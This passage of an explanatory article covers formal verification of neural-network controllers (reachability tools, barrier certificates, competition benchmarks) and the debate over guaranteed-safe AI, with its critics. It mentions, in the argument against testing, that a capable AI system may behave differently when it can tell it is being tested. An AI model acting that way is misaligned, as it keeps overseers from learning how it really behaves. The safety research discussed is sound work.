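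To prove such a property, a tool starts with all possible initial states and computes a set that contains every command the network might give. It then computes a set that contains every state the machine might reach under those commands. The tool repeats both steps, starting each time from the previous overestimate of the reachable states, until it has covered the required time period.

The error can grow quickly. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool encloses the result in an upright square. The square's sides grow by a factor of √2 each time, so after 40 steps they are about a million times too long, although the true set hasn't grown. Tilted shapes such as zonotopes avoid this error, but the network and nonlinear physics add others.

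Something similar happened with a spacecraft that has to dock within a speed limit. Its controller acts once per second for 40 seconds. Simulations looked stable, but the set computed by the tool CORA grew out of control, and no tool solved the benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit's nonlinear form. The margin is also small. At one corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded when its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

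Training a controller on sets of states instead of single states can make it easier to verify. In one navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on single states and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets. Both had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and no controller in the competition had more than about 1,000 neurons.

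Barrier certificates avoid following the system through time. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- Wherever B is zero, the system's motion makes it decrease.

If the system went from an initial state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. For example, suppose a system moves towards zero at the rate dx/dt = −x, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe when x is at least 2 or at most −2. The function B = x² − 2 satisfies the conditions because it is at most −1 at the start, is at least 2 in the unsafe region, and changes at the rate −2x² = −4 where it is zero.

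For complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the barrier certificate B. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds sound bounds for all three conditions into the training objective, so a loss of zero proves that the network meets them. The resulting safety proof covers unlimited time, but only for the equations that describe the system.

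### Should advanced AI come with guarantees?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending such guarantees to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

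They argue that testing is insufficient because tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, while a highly capable system will face new ones and may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. If one failure could be catastrophic, developers can't wait for failures and fix them afterwards.

Critics answer that nobody can write the specification. "Never advise 'clear of conflict' here" is precise, but "do no serious harm" isn't, and even the ACAS Xu experts wrote a property that turned out to be too strict. Supporters can reply that many useful specifications are narrow, such as keeping a power grid within its voltage limits. This reply is good for AI systems with a defined task but much weaker for a general assistant, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance.

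The world model raises a similar problem. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about threats such as engineered viruses. Even for simple machines, small differences in a model can change the result. For a pendulum in the ARCH competition, three tools proved the controller works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation.

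Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. One partial remedy is to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup system when they disagree. This works only if the disagreement appears before the harm occurs.

The competition results most directly support the objection about scale. Verifiers that leave 77 of 200 queries unresolved on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters are nowhere near able to prove comparable properties of a large language model. But a guarantee may not require verifying the large model itself. The model could write a small controller or program together with a proof, and a simple checker could accept or reject the result. The labour involved also seems to be shrinking, since AI wrote most of Vibecheck's code. This approach suits tasks whose output is small enough to check. It doesn't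 cover a model that advises people directly, because the effects of advice depend on how people respond.

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object that even a correct certificate may not provide security. One problem is what they call detection without distinction. Suppose a classifier outputs A for inputs below zero and B for inputs above it. If an attacker moves an input from −0.3 to 0.2, the classifier outputs B with a valid certified radius of 0.2. The certificate shows that further changes smaller than 0.2 won't alter the output, but it doesn't show whether someone has already changed the input. Cullen and colleagues add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may read "guaranteed" as a much broader promise than the mathematics supports.

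A larger radius would help only if users also knew how far attackers can move an input. Properties over a fixed region don't depend on where an input came from, so users don't have to distinguish altered inputs from original ones. If the network never advises "clear of conflict" in a region, an attacker can't obtain that advice by altering the sensor readings within that region. The attacker can still move the readings out of the region, so the sensors also need protection.
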